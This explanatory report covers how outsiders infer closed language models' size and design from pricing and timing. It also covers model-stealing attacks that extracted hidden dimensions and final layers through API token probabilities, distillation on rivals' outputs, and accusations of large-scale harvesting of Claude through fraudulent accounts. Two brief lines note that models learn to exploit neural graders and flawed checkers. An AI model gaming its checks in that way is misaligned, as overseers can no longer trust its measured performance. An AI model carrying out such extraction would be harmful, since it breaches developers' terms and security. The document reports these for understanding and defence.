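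Every model can run at various combinations of speed and cost. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates this range by finding, for each cost per token, the batch size (how many requests are processed together) and division of work among chips that give the fastest answers. It compares the results with figures from companies that sell access to models. The calculation requires knowing the model's design. A rival trying to infer that design sees only the combination the developer chose to sell, and could mistake a small model run inefficiently for a large one run well.

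Output is also only part of what customers pay for. Epoch AI gives the example of a request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 100,000 input tokens that the service has already processed and stored, 1,000 new input tokens and a 1,000-token answer. The customer pays 5 cents for the stored tokens, 0.6 cents for the new ones and 2.5 cents for the answer. Output therefore brings in less than a third of the revenue from this request, and an outsider who counts only output revenue will misjudge the margin.

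DeepSeek's figures show how inaccurate it can be to estimate a model's speed from its price. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens. An outsider who assumed that eight chips cost $16 an hour and that DeepSeek had a 50% margin would have inferred about 4,100 tokens a second. DeepSeek reported about 14,800 from each eight-chip server that was generating answers. It put the day's chip costs at $87,072 and said that its traffic would have brought in $562,027 if it had charged R1's full price for everything, a margin of 84.5%. It earned much less because it charged less for another model, discounted prices at night and offered its app for free. By these figures, R1's low price was still above the cost of serving it, though they exclude research and staff.

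Rivals can estimate cost more confidently for open-weight models because several hosts compete to sell the same weights. Closed models have no such market. Pope argues that their developers still have to price close to cost because a competitor could otherwise undercut them, but this holds only if the competitor has a comparable model to sell.

### Clues about design

The pattern of a developer's prices may show more than their level. Google charged 50% more for Gemini 3.1 once a prompt passed 200,000 tokens. Pope takes this as a sign that reading the KV cache begins to take longer than the arithmetic at about that length. If so, a rival can estimate how many bytes the model stores for each token of text:

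bytes per token = active parameters / (300 × prompt length).

The 300 is roughly the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed on most recent chips, adjusted for the size of each number. Pope assumed 100 billion active parameters and got 1,667 bytes, which is plausible for several known designs. But that parameter count was a guess, and 300 billion would give 5,000 bytes. Google may also have chosen 200,000 because it is a round number.

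Pope applied similar reasoning to the prices for storing a prompt for five minutes or an hour. Providers save money by choosing a type of memory that they can read in full in about the time they keep the data. A full read takes around a minute for flash storage and an hour for a spinning disk, so Pope guessed that the two prices corresponded to flash and disk. Patel had first suggested two faster kinds of memory, and the price list alone was not enough to settle the question.

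Timing can test some of these guesses. OpenAI charges double for input once a prompt to GPT-5.6 passes 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's price per token stays the same up to a million. Epoch AI wanted to know if the models also differed in how they process long prompts. It sent four of them prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, told them to reply with only the word "OK", and timed the first token of each reply. It then fitted the curve

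time = α + βx + γx²,

where x is the prompt's length in millions of tokens. A model that compares every token with all earlier ones does about four times as many comparisons when the prompt doubles, which shows up as a large γ. Cheaper designs limit the comparisons, and their γ is close to zero.

| Model | γ | Time added by 10,000 more tokens, at 100,000 | The same, at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
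| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 0.07 s | 0.22 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 | 0.14 s | 0.32 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

Epoch AI concludes that the two companies made very different design choices. The evidence for Sonnet is good, because three ways of allowing for network delays and queues gave nearly the same result. The measurements establish little about Opus, because its 95% interval for γ runs from −6.3 to 9.7, which includes Terra's value.

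The method can also detect changes between versions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a 59% lower γ than GPT-6 Sol. Compared with GPT-6 Sol, it took about a second longer to start answering a 50,000-token prompt, but 2.3 seconds less for an 850,000-token prompt. A rival could conclude that OpenAI had found a more efficient way to handle long prompts, and could look for candidate techniques in open-weight models such as Kimi K3. But the rival couldn't tell which technique OpenAI had used, or whether the change was in the model or the serving software.

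### What a price cut tells rivals

In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, had cost $15 and $75. A competitor would want to know whether Anthropic had found a way to produce tokens for a third of the cost.

If Anthropic had a 50% margin on Opus 4.1, which sold for $75 per million output tokens, its cost was $37.50, and it would have lost money at Opus 4.5's price of $25 unless that cost had fallen. If the margin was 80%, the cost was $15, and Anthropic could have cut the price to $25 with no technical improvement and kept a 40% margin. Opus 4.5 also generated text faster than the original Opus 4, which suggests that something technical changed. The model may have been smaller, but running the same model on newer chips would look much the same from outside.

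The cut from $75 to $25 per million tokens was better evidence about the market. Any company selling a comparable model at $75 now had to justify the difference, whatever its own costs were. A lower price also reduces what a copier can earn. A rival that planned to sell 10 trillion tokens would bring in $250 million instead of $750 million. So a price cut can persuade a rival that a cheaper method exists while making it less attractive to match the model.

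In September 2025, DeepSeek cut its output price from $1.68 to $0.42 per million tokens. The same day, it released the weights of an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, and a paper on its "sparse attention", in which the model relates each token to only a selected part of the earlier text, so rivals no longer had to guess at the method. But the 75% cut didn't show how much the method saved, because sparse attention helps mainly with long texts and DeepSeek lowered the price of short ones too.

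### Exact measurements from token probabilities

In 2024 two groups of researchers showed that outsiders could learn something more precise than a ceiling about closed models. At the time, some APIs returned token probabilities along with the text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues used these probabilities to recover the hidden dimension of several models, which is how many numbers a model uses to represent each token internally. It was 1,024 for OpenAI's small model Ada and 2,048 for Babbage, another small one. For less than $20, the researchers also recovered the whole final layer of both models, up to a mathematical ambiguity that doesn't affect the output. They also found the hidden dimension of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

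Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension at about 4,096, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. A standard model without experts has about

12 × layers × (hidden dimension)²

weights, apart from its vocabulary. With 32 layers, a common number for that width, this comes to 6.4 billion. The researchers accordingly guessed at a model of about 7 billion parameters, but noted that a model with experts could have far more. An exact measurement of one dimension thus still left the total uncertain, and it gave a competitor no data or training method.

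OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to results from Carlini and colleagues. OpenAI, for example, restricted how customers could combine token probabilities with a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since customers of the leading closed models usually get few token probabilities or none.

### How accurate the estimates have been

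The work on Ada and Babbage also confirmed an earlier estimate of their sizes. In 2021 Leo Gao of EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, compared the two models' test scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-3 models of known size. Gao concluded that Ada had about 350 million parameters and Babbage about 1.3 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper listed models of those sizes with hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, the same dimensions Carlini and colleagues later found. Gao had an unusual advantage, however, because OpenAI had published a table of candidate models to compare against.

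Later estimates have relied on less evidence. The Batch's figure for Kimi K3's active parameters was about half the true number, even though Moonshot had announced the total and the share of experts in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* put GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion. It was probably right that both were far smaller than GPT-4, but neither developer has published a parameter count to check the estimates against.

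Estimates of training compute, the total arithmetic used in training, have consistently been too high for Anthropic's models. In early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of a new generation of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to a correction that Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic then told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars".

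Anthropic made a broader correction on December 4, 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable available at the time.

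One forum writer revised an estimate in public as a result. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters. The guess rested on how much computing Anthropic had probably used to train them and on the memory of the chips likely to serve them. Nesov then checked it against prices and reported profit margins. Replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov lowered the figure to about 450 billion. The usual rule of thumb shows how the two numbers relate to compute:

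training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Nesov had assumed 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The revised guess uses 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵. Because developers tend to train larger models on more text, an error in the estimated size affects both the parameter count and the token count used in the calculation.

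Even after the correction, it was unclear which assumption had been wrong. Nesov also changed the assumed chip efficiency and arithmetic precision, because a smaller model alone would have implied even higher profit margins than other analysts had reported. Anthropic gave only an upper limit and did not name the models it covered, so 450 billion is still a guess.

Outsiders may have guessed too high because they wrongly took better performance as evidence of more computing. Kaplan's data, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Reinforcement learning can produce gains like these without a larger model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also had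 a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149.

Both corrections came from Anthropic, which chose when to make them, and both made it look more efficient. A developer whose compute had been underestimated would have less reason to correct the estimate. Anthropic's statements are therefore good evidence about Claude, but they don't show that estimates for OpenAI or Google are also too high.

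OpenAI and Google know what it costs them to serve a model of a given size at a given speed, what they pay for chips and how much of the chips' capacity they use. Outside analysts have to guess these numbers when they make public estimates from a model's price and speed. A frontier developer can probably estimate a competitor's model more accurately than analysts can, but it has no reason to publish the result, so outsiders can't check it.

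Anthropic treated even a rough upper limit on its training compute as valuable to competitors. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons and that disclosing it would put Anthropic at some disadvantage. McCandlish thought the issue's public importance now outweighed that disadvantage, partly because regulators use training compute to decide which models to cover. Rivals that had attributed Anthropic's results to enormous training runs now have a reason to look for better methods.

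## Training a model on a rival's outputs

A company that can't work out how a rival trained its model can still buy the model's answers and train on those. To improve its own model at geometry, for example, it could send the rival's API 100,000 geometry problems, save the worked solutions and train its model to reproduce them. If each solution takes 2,000 tokens, all 100,000 cost $10,000 at the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.1. This method is called distillation, with the rival's model as the teacher and the company's model as the student. API terms usually forbid customers from using distillation to build a competing product.

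### From questions to a trained student

To train a model on a rival's outputs, a company first needs prompts. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting them is now often the hardest part. He puts the usual size of a fine-tuning set at around a million prompts.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested each step of the process in more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step at a time to isolate its effect. In a typical experiment, they collected 31,600 questions with answers, fine-tuned the same small model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 7 billion parameters) on them and measured its average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

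The choice of questions made a large difference. The researchers tried 27 sources of programming questions, including contests, web forums and other models. The best source led to an average score 17.2 points higher than the worst. Combining the two best sources scored about 5 points higher than mixing 16, so the quality of the questions mattered more than their variety. The researchers then used a cheap model to find the harder questions. They had it either rate each question's difficulty or try to answer the questions, and in the second case they kept those with the longest answers. This added 4 to 6 points compared with choosing at random.

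Next, the company collects the teacher's answers. It can ask each question several times, because the answers will vary. Guha and colleagues found that collecting 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting one answer to each of many more questions. A company with only 50,000 good questions can therefore make 800,000 examples.

Developers often discard bad answers before training. When DeepSeek prepared its data from R1, it kept only correct answers to the reasoning questions and removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. But Guha and colleagues found no filter that clearly beat keeping everything. On mathematics questions, having a GPT model check the answers led to an average score of 40.0, compared with 41.6 for a random selection of the same size. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used R1's answers to 920 old AIME problems and kept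 the wrong ones, about 15% of the total. A trace that ends in a wrong answer probably still contains many sound steps the student can learn from.

The company then fine-tunes the student. The student reads a question and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log(probability the student gave to the teacher's token).

The loss is 0.69 if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if it gave 90%. Guha and colleagues' largest run used 1.2 million examples and raised the small model's score on the 2025 AIME from 8.0% to 53.3%.

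Fine-tuning is usually only the first stage of post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses the student model's own attempts, which the company can't buy from a rival.

### Probabilities and printed text

Distillation originally used more information than a customer of a closed model can normally buy. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match all the probabilities that a larger one produced. One of their tasks was recognising handwritten digits. For each picture, a network computes a score *z* for every digit and converts the scores into probabilities:

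probability of digit *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

*T* is called the temperature and is normally 1. Ignoring the other digits, suppose a picture of a 2 scores 10 as a 2, 5 as a 3 and 0 as a 7. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.67% and 0.005%, which tell the student little more than the label "2" would. At a temperature of 5, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student can easily learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

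The student minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = *w* × *T*² × (−Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*) + (1 − *w*) × (−log *q* of the correct digit).

Here *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* is the student's. The first part of the formula compares *p* with *q* at the high temperature, and the second compares *q* with the true label at a temperature of 1. A high temperature shrinks the first part's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about *T*², so the formula multiplies that part by *T*² to compensate. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving the true labels much less weight than the teacher's probabilities.

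The large network made 67 errors on the test pictures, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another test, the smaller network's training pictures included no 3s. After its bias against answering "3" was corrected, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits, which it could not have learned from the labels alone.

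A language model chooses its next token in the same way, but from many thousands of candidates instead of ten digits. The customer sees only the chosen token. If the teacher would continue with "so" 60% of the time and "therefore" 30% of the time, the student's training example contains only one of them and doesn't show that the other was also acceptable. The customer could estimate the 30% to within about 5 percentage points by requesting 100 continuations from the same position, but doing the same for a whole 5,000-token answer would mean repeating this at 5,000 positions.

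Training on many examples recovers some of this. If the teacher prints token *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the student's average loss on the printed text is

−Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*,

which is the first part of Hinton and colleagues' loss at a temperature of 1. Printed text therefore pushes the student towards the same result, but it is noisier, so the student needs more of it. The very small probabilities are mostly lost, because a token with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never appear. The newsletter Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data, since APIs don't supply what the 2015 method needs. A customer who gets no reasoning trace loses much more, because the student then sees that 17 × 24 is 408 but not how to work it out.

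A model's outputs can also reveal things that its developer did not mean to share. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that open models often produce text that closely matches their post-training examples in meaning, though usually not word for word. A model trained on a rival's outputs may therefore be training partly on the rival's own post-training data.

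### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on the teacher model's answers gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. Suppose each token it writes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being one the teacher would not write. The chance that a 5,000-token answer contains no such token is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. After the first such token, the student has to continue a text unlike those it trained on.

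On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score it. The teacher reads the student's text and computes the probability that it would have given to each token. A common way to score a token is

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the student gave its token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 80%, the score is +0.47, and training makes the token more likely. The student gets a score for every token, so it can learn where a solution went wrong, whereas R1-Zero's reinforcement learning gave one reward for the whole answer. Lambert reports that post-training increasingly relies on a version of this method with several teachers, which can each specialise in a different kind of task.

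This method needs the probabilities that the teacher assigns to text the student wrote. A developer can compute these for its own models and for any open-weight model. A customer of a closed model can usually only ask the teacher to grade each answer, which gives one score per answer instead of thousands.

Lambert argues that the strongest closed models are too expensive to use as graders during reinforcement learning, and that grading is too messy to help much. The strength of the first objection depends on the scale of training. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million answers. If each had 5,000 tokens and the grader wrote 1,000 tokens about it, grading the whole run with Fable 5.1 would cost around $530,000. A frontier developer could afford that, though it might not want to pay for a much larger run with agents whose attempts take hours. The second objection is more serious, since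 models tend to learn to exploit neural graders.

### From style to reasoning

In 2023, training on a rival's outputs looked like a poor way to catch up. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of material from ChatGPT, much of it conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's in a blind test, and rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal or better.

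The imitation models did much worse on benchmarks. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training on ChatGPT's outputs and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, the model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and after the largest amount of training it did so in 81%. GPT-4 judged 57% of its answers authoritative in tone before training and 98% afterwards.

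Copying a narrow skill worked better. When the researchers trained the same model on about 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27, closing almost two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. They concluded that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it already knows, and that the better way to match ChatGPT more generally is to start with a better base model.

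The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and released in January 2025 started from better base models, in the Qwen and Llama families, and also trained on full reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, 29 times as many as in Gudibande and colleagues' largest set. About half the examples were mathematics and a quarter were code. The models received supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning.

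| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 97.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 94.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 93.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 92.8% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 83.9% | 16.9% |
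| GPT-4o, for comparison | Undisclosed | 9.3% | 49.9% | 74.6% | 32.9% |

The largest Qwen student scored within about ten points of R1 on all four tests. It needs far less memory than R1 but nearly as much arithmetic, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, while the student uses all 32 billion of its own. The 1.5-billion-parameter student is much cheaper to run and much weaker.

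Several things had changed since 2023, and the results don't show how much each mattered. The base models were better, and there was far more data. The students could also learn from the traces how to work through a problem, including how to check a step or start again when stuck. These habits are arguably a style too, but a model that copies them solves more problems and writes much more. On one set of 2024 contest problems, R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem and GPT-4o wrote 711, so some of the students' improvement probably came from working longer.

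DeepSeek spent only about 5,000 GPU hours making the examples, or $10,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. At the same price, all of R1's post-training cost $294,000, excluding the base model. A rival would pay API prices instead. For 4.3 billion tokens, it would pay $9,400 at the $2.19 per million that DeepSeek charged for R1, or $215,000 at Fable 5.1's price. Any answers the rival discarded would add to the cost.

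DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, using only reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. This model scored 47.0% on the AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 72.6% and 62.1% for the student distilled from R1. A smaller model could thus learn more from R1's outputs than from reinforcement learning alone, with much less computing.

These scores are less exact than they look. The AIME has 30 questions a year, and *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that single runs of the 32-billion-parameter student on the 2024 exam ranged from 60% to 80%. The student averaged 71.6% over repeated runs, close to DeepSeek's figure. For the 7-billion-parameter student, DeepSeek reports 49.1% on GPQA Diamond, but Guha and colleagues measured 33.2%. They reported that their own model beat this student by 20.5 points on that test, but the lead is only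 4.6 points if DeepSeek's figure is right.

The students might also have memorised old exam questions. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives some evidence against this. It tested the 7-billion-parameter student on contests from as late as 2026, a year after DeepSeek released the model, and the student scored 46.5% on the 2024 AIME, 37.9% on the 2025 AIME and 43.1% on the 2026 AIME. Over eight contests it averaged 33.7%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant of the same size, averaged 6.9%. The student had evidently learned something it could apply to new problems, at least in competition mathematics.

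### Choosing a teacher

The best model is often not the best teacher. Guha and colleagues compared three teachers: R1, Alibaba's smaller QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. R1 beat QwQ-32B by 9 points on a programming benchmark, 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 points on a set of Indian engineering entrance exams. But models trained on QwQ-32B's outputs did better than those trained on R1's. With mathematics questions as training data, their average scores over all eight benchmarks were 44.2 with QwQ-32B as the teacher and 41.6 with R1. With programming questions, the averages were 44.2 and 42.3. Training on Phi-4-reasoning-plus's outputs led to scores of about 30.

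It isn't clear why. QwQ-32B and the student both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so QwQ-32B's text may have been easier for the student to imitate. Teachers also write differently. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), which tried a wide range of teachers on five students, notes that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models write concise traces and R1 more detailed ones. It proposes picking traces by their "informative alignment", meaning that a trace should teach the student something new but stay fairly close to what the student might write itself.

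Guha and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter student, and a much larger student might make better use of a stronger teacher. But Lambert says that the teams behind both OpenThoughts and Olmo 3 have found it very hard to switch to the strongest available models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model. Interconnects adds that researchers have seen many cases of a teacher's outputs making the student worse.

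A rival therefore has to run experiments to find out which teacher suits its student, rather than simply buying answers from the top-ranked model. The best teacher may be an open-weight model that it can download. The strongest closed model matters most in fields where no other model is good enough to teach. Lambert's example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which the leading American models were far ahead. A few correct solutions from one of them could give a student a start that it couldn't easily get elsewhere.

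### What the student doesn't learn

A model trained on another model's outputs mostly improves at what those outputs cover, and can get worse at other things. The scores Guha and colleagues got by training on QwQ-32B's outputs show this pattern when compared with the starting model's scores.

| Training questions | Code | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 |
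| Code only | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 |
| Mathematics only | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 |

Training on programming questions improved results in programming, mathematics and science. Training on mathematics helped with science, where many problems need calculation, but cut the average programming score by more than a third. Guha and colleagues avoided this drop in their final model by mixing all three subjects. A rival that wanted a good general assistant would need examples from many more fields, and would have to check that each new set did not worsen performance in another field.

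Factual knowledge transfers badly, especially to small students. The 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH-500 but less than half of its score on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA figure overstates the transfer, because the questions have four options and guessing gets 25%. R1 scored 46.5 points above that level and the student 8.8, about a fifth as much. The 32-billion-parameter student kept four-fifths of R1's margin over guessing. A small model may not have room for the facts, and a trace that uses a fact once teaches it poorly.

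OpenAI's "mini" models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI notes that people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of direct comparisons, but that the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. A customer who wants help with an email may not notice the difference. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

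Ordinary tests can also miss changes in a student's behaviour. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a student may match its teacher at predicting text and still be less truthful or worse at recognising unethical conduct. The transfer data may contain few examples of either, and a small student tends to favour the most common patterns. Extra training repaired some of the damage. In one set of students, it improved a measure of ethical judgement by 5% to 9% and a measure of truthfulness by 2% to 5%, with little effect on how well the students predicted text. The largest student in the study had only 1.2 billion parameters, so the problem may be less severe in the models a frontier developer would train.

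Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT produced less toxic text as they were trained on more of its output, because they had learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. Refusals are easier to copy than accuracy about rare facts because they have a recognisable form and appear in many conversations.

Skills that a model acquires by trial and error are harder to copy from finished work. For an agent that fixes software bugs, a thousand successful repairs by the teacher show the student what a good repair looks like, but they contain few of the student's own typical mistakes, such as editing the wrong file and then relying on a test that doesn't cover it. To learn to avoid these mistakes, the student has to make them in a working environment and get feedback that they failed.

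### Overtaking the teacher

Training a student model to match its teacher does not reward it for becoming better than the teacher. The loss is −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the teacher's probability for option *i* and *qᵢ* is the student's, and it is lowest when the two models' probabilities are equal. If the teacher picks the wrong next step 30% of the time, a student that does the same has a lower loss than one that always picks the right step.

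Filtering a teacher model's outputs can partly get around the teacher's limits. R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems on an average attempt, but it solved 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A developer that keeps only correct answers can therefore train the student on solutions to problems that the teacher usually gets wrong. This requires a way to check the answers, which is easy for the AIME but difficult for legal advice. A developer can also combine teachers with different strengths. Interconnects attributes much of Claude Sonnet's former lead over Anthropic's larger Opus to distillation from internal versions of Opus, which a rival would not have access to.

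Reinforcement learning is the more general way for a student model to surpass its teacher, because it rewards correct answers rather than similarity to the teacher's. Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that it produces the largest gains in current models and that distilled data mainly provide a starting point. Under the GRPO method that DeepSeek used, the student learns from a question only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 attempts will contain a success only 15% of the time. If distillation first raises that chance to 10%, a group will contain a success 81% of the time, so the same amount of computing yields more than five times as many groups it can learn from.

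A student model can also make this start without a teacher, but that takes more computing. Beren suggests that a developer could have the model attempt each problem many times, train it on its best attempts and repeat. DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning can work on a small model that had seen no reasoning traces. It took a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024, the month before o1 came out, and trained it for about 10,000 steps. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard assistant version.

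Newer small models improve faster. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 17.8% on the eight mathematics contests. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 36.0%, and 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 39.9%. But Qwen3 came out after R1, so the base model may already have learned from reasoning traces on the web. If so, the reinforcement learning relied more on other models than it appears to have.

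Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, since fine-tuning then accounts for a smaller share of the final performance. This judgement from experience is plausible, but nobody outside the leading companies can measure the shares. Even a small contribution may matter a lot if it comes early. A student model that can't solve any problems in a new field learns nothing from practising there, so a few thousand good examples to start from could save months of work.

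Epoch AI roughly estimates that a company can use distillation to approach a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also made other improvements, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as the most that distillation could have contributed.

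A rival that buys answers still needs a good base model, because the answers mostly teach the student model to use what it has already learned. The rival also needs chips, since most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the student's own attempts. It has to build the environments where the student trains and the programs that check its work. Beren considers building these harder than getting the student started, because a student will exploit any flaw in a checker and stop improving if the tasks are too similar.

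A company with none of these can still use a rival's answers to build a cheap model for a narrow task. A frontier developer has all of them, and its own model may be better than the rival's in most fields, so it would gain little from copying everything the rival's model can do. But it could save time in the few fields where the rival is ahead.

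## The dispute over how far copied outputs explain China's progress

In November 2026 a US official told Reuters that Washington regards large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the Reuters report with both views. Making American models' answers harder to get could preserve much of their developers' lead if the official is right, but would only delay Chinese developers if the other two are.

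### The accusations and the replies

The accusations began in early 2025. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to American lawmakers in February 2026.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had collected nearly 29 million more (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's September report on misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives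 much higher counts.

| Company | February accusation | June accusation | September accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million (April 22 to June 5) | 151 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | No count |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | – | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
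| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February total. Adding the June figure would count some exchanges twice because the two periods for Alibaba overlap.

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (as Z.AI). The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say that it greatly shortens development and lowers its cost, but they don't say by how much.

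The companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusation. In June, Alibaba had not answered questions from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quote an expert, Tian Feng, who said that developers everywhere use distillation and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September of training on Claude transcripts bought from resellers.

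China's commerce ministry responded to the agencies on September 9. It called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that American developers also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) also report that the ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, but they don't name any of those companies.

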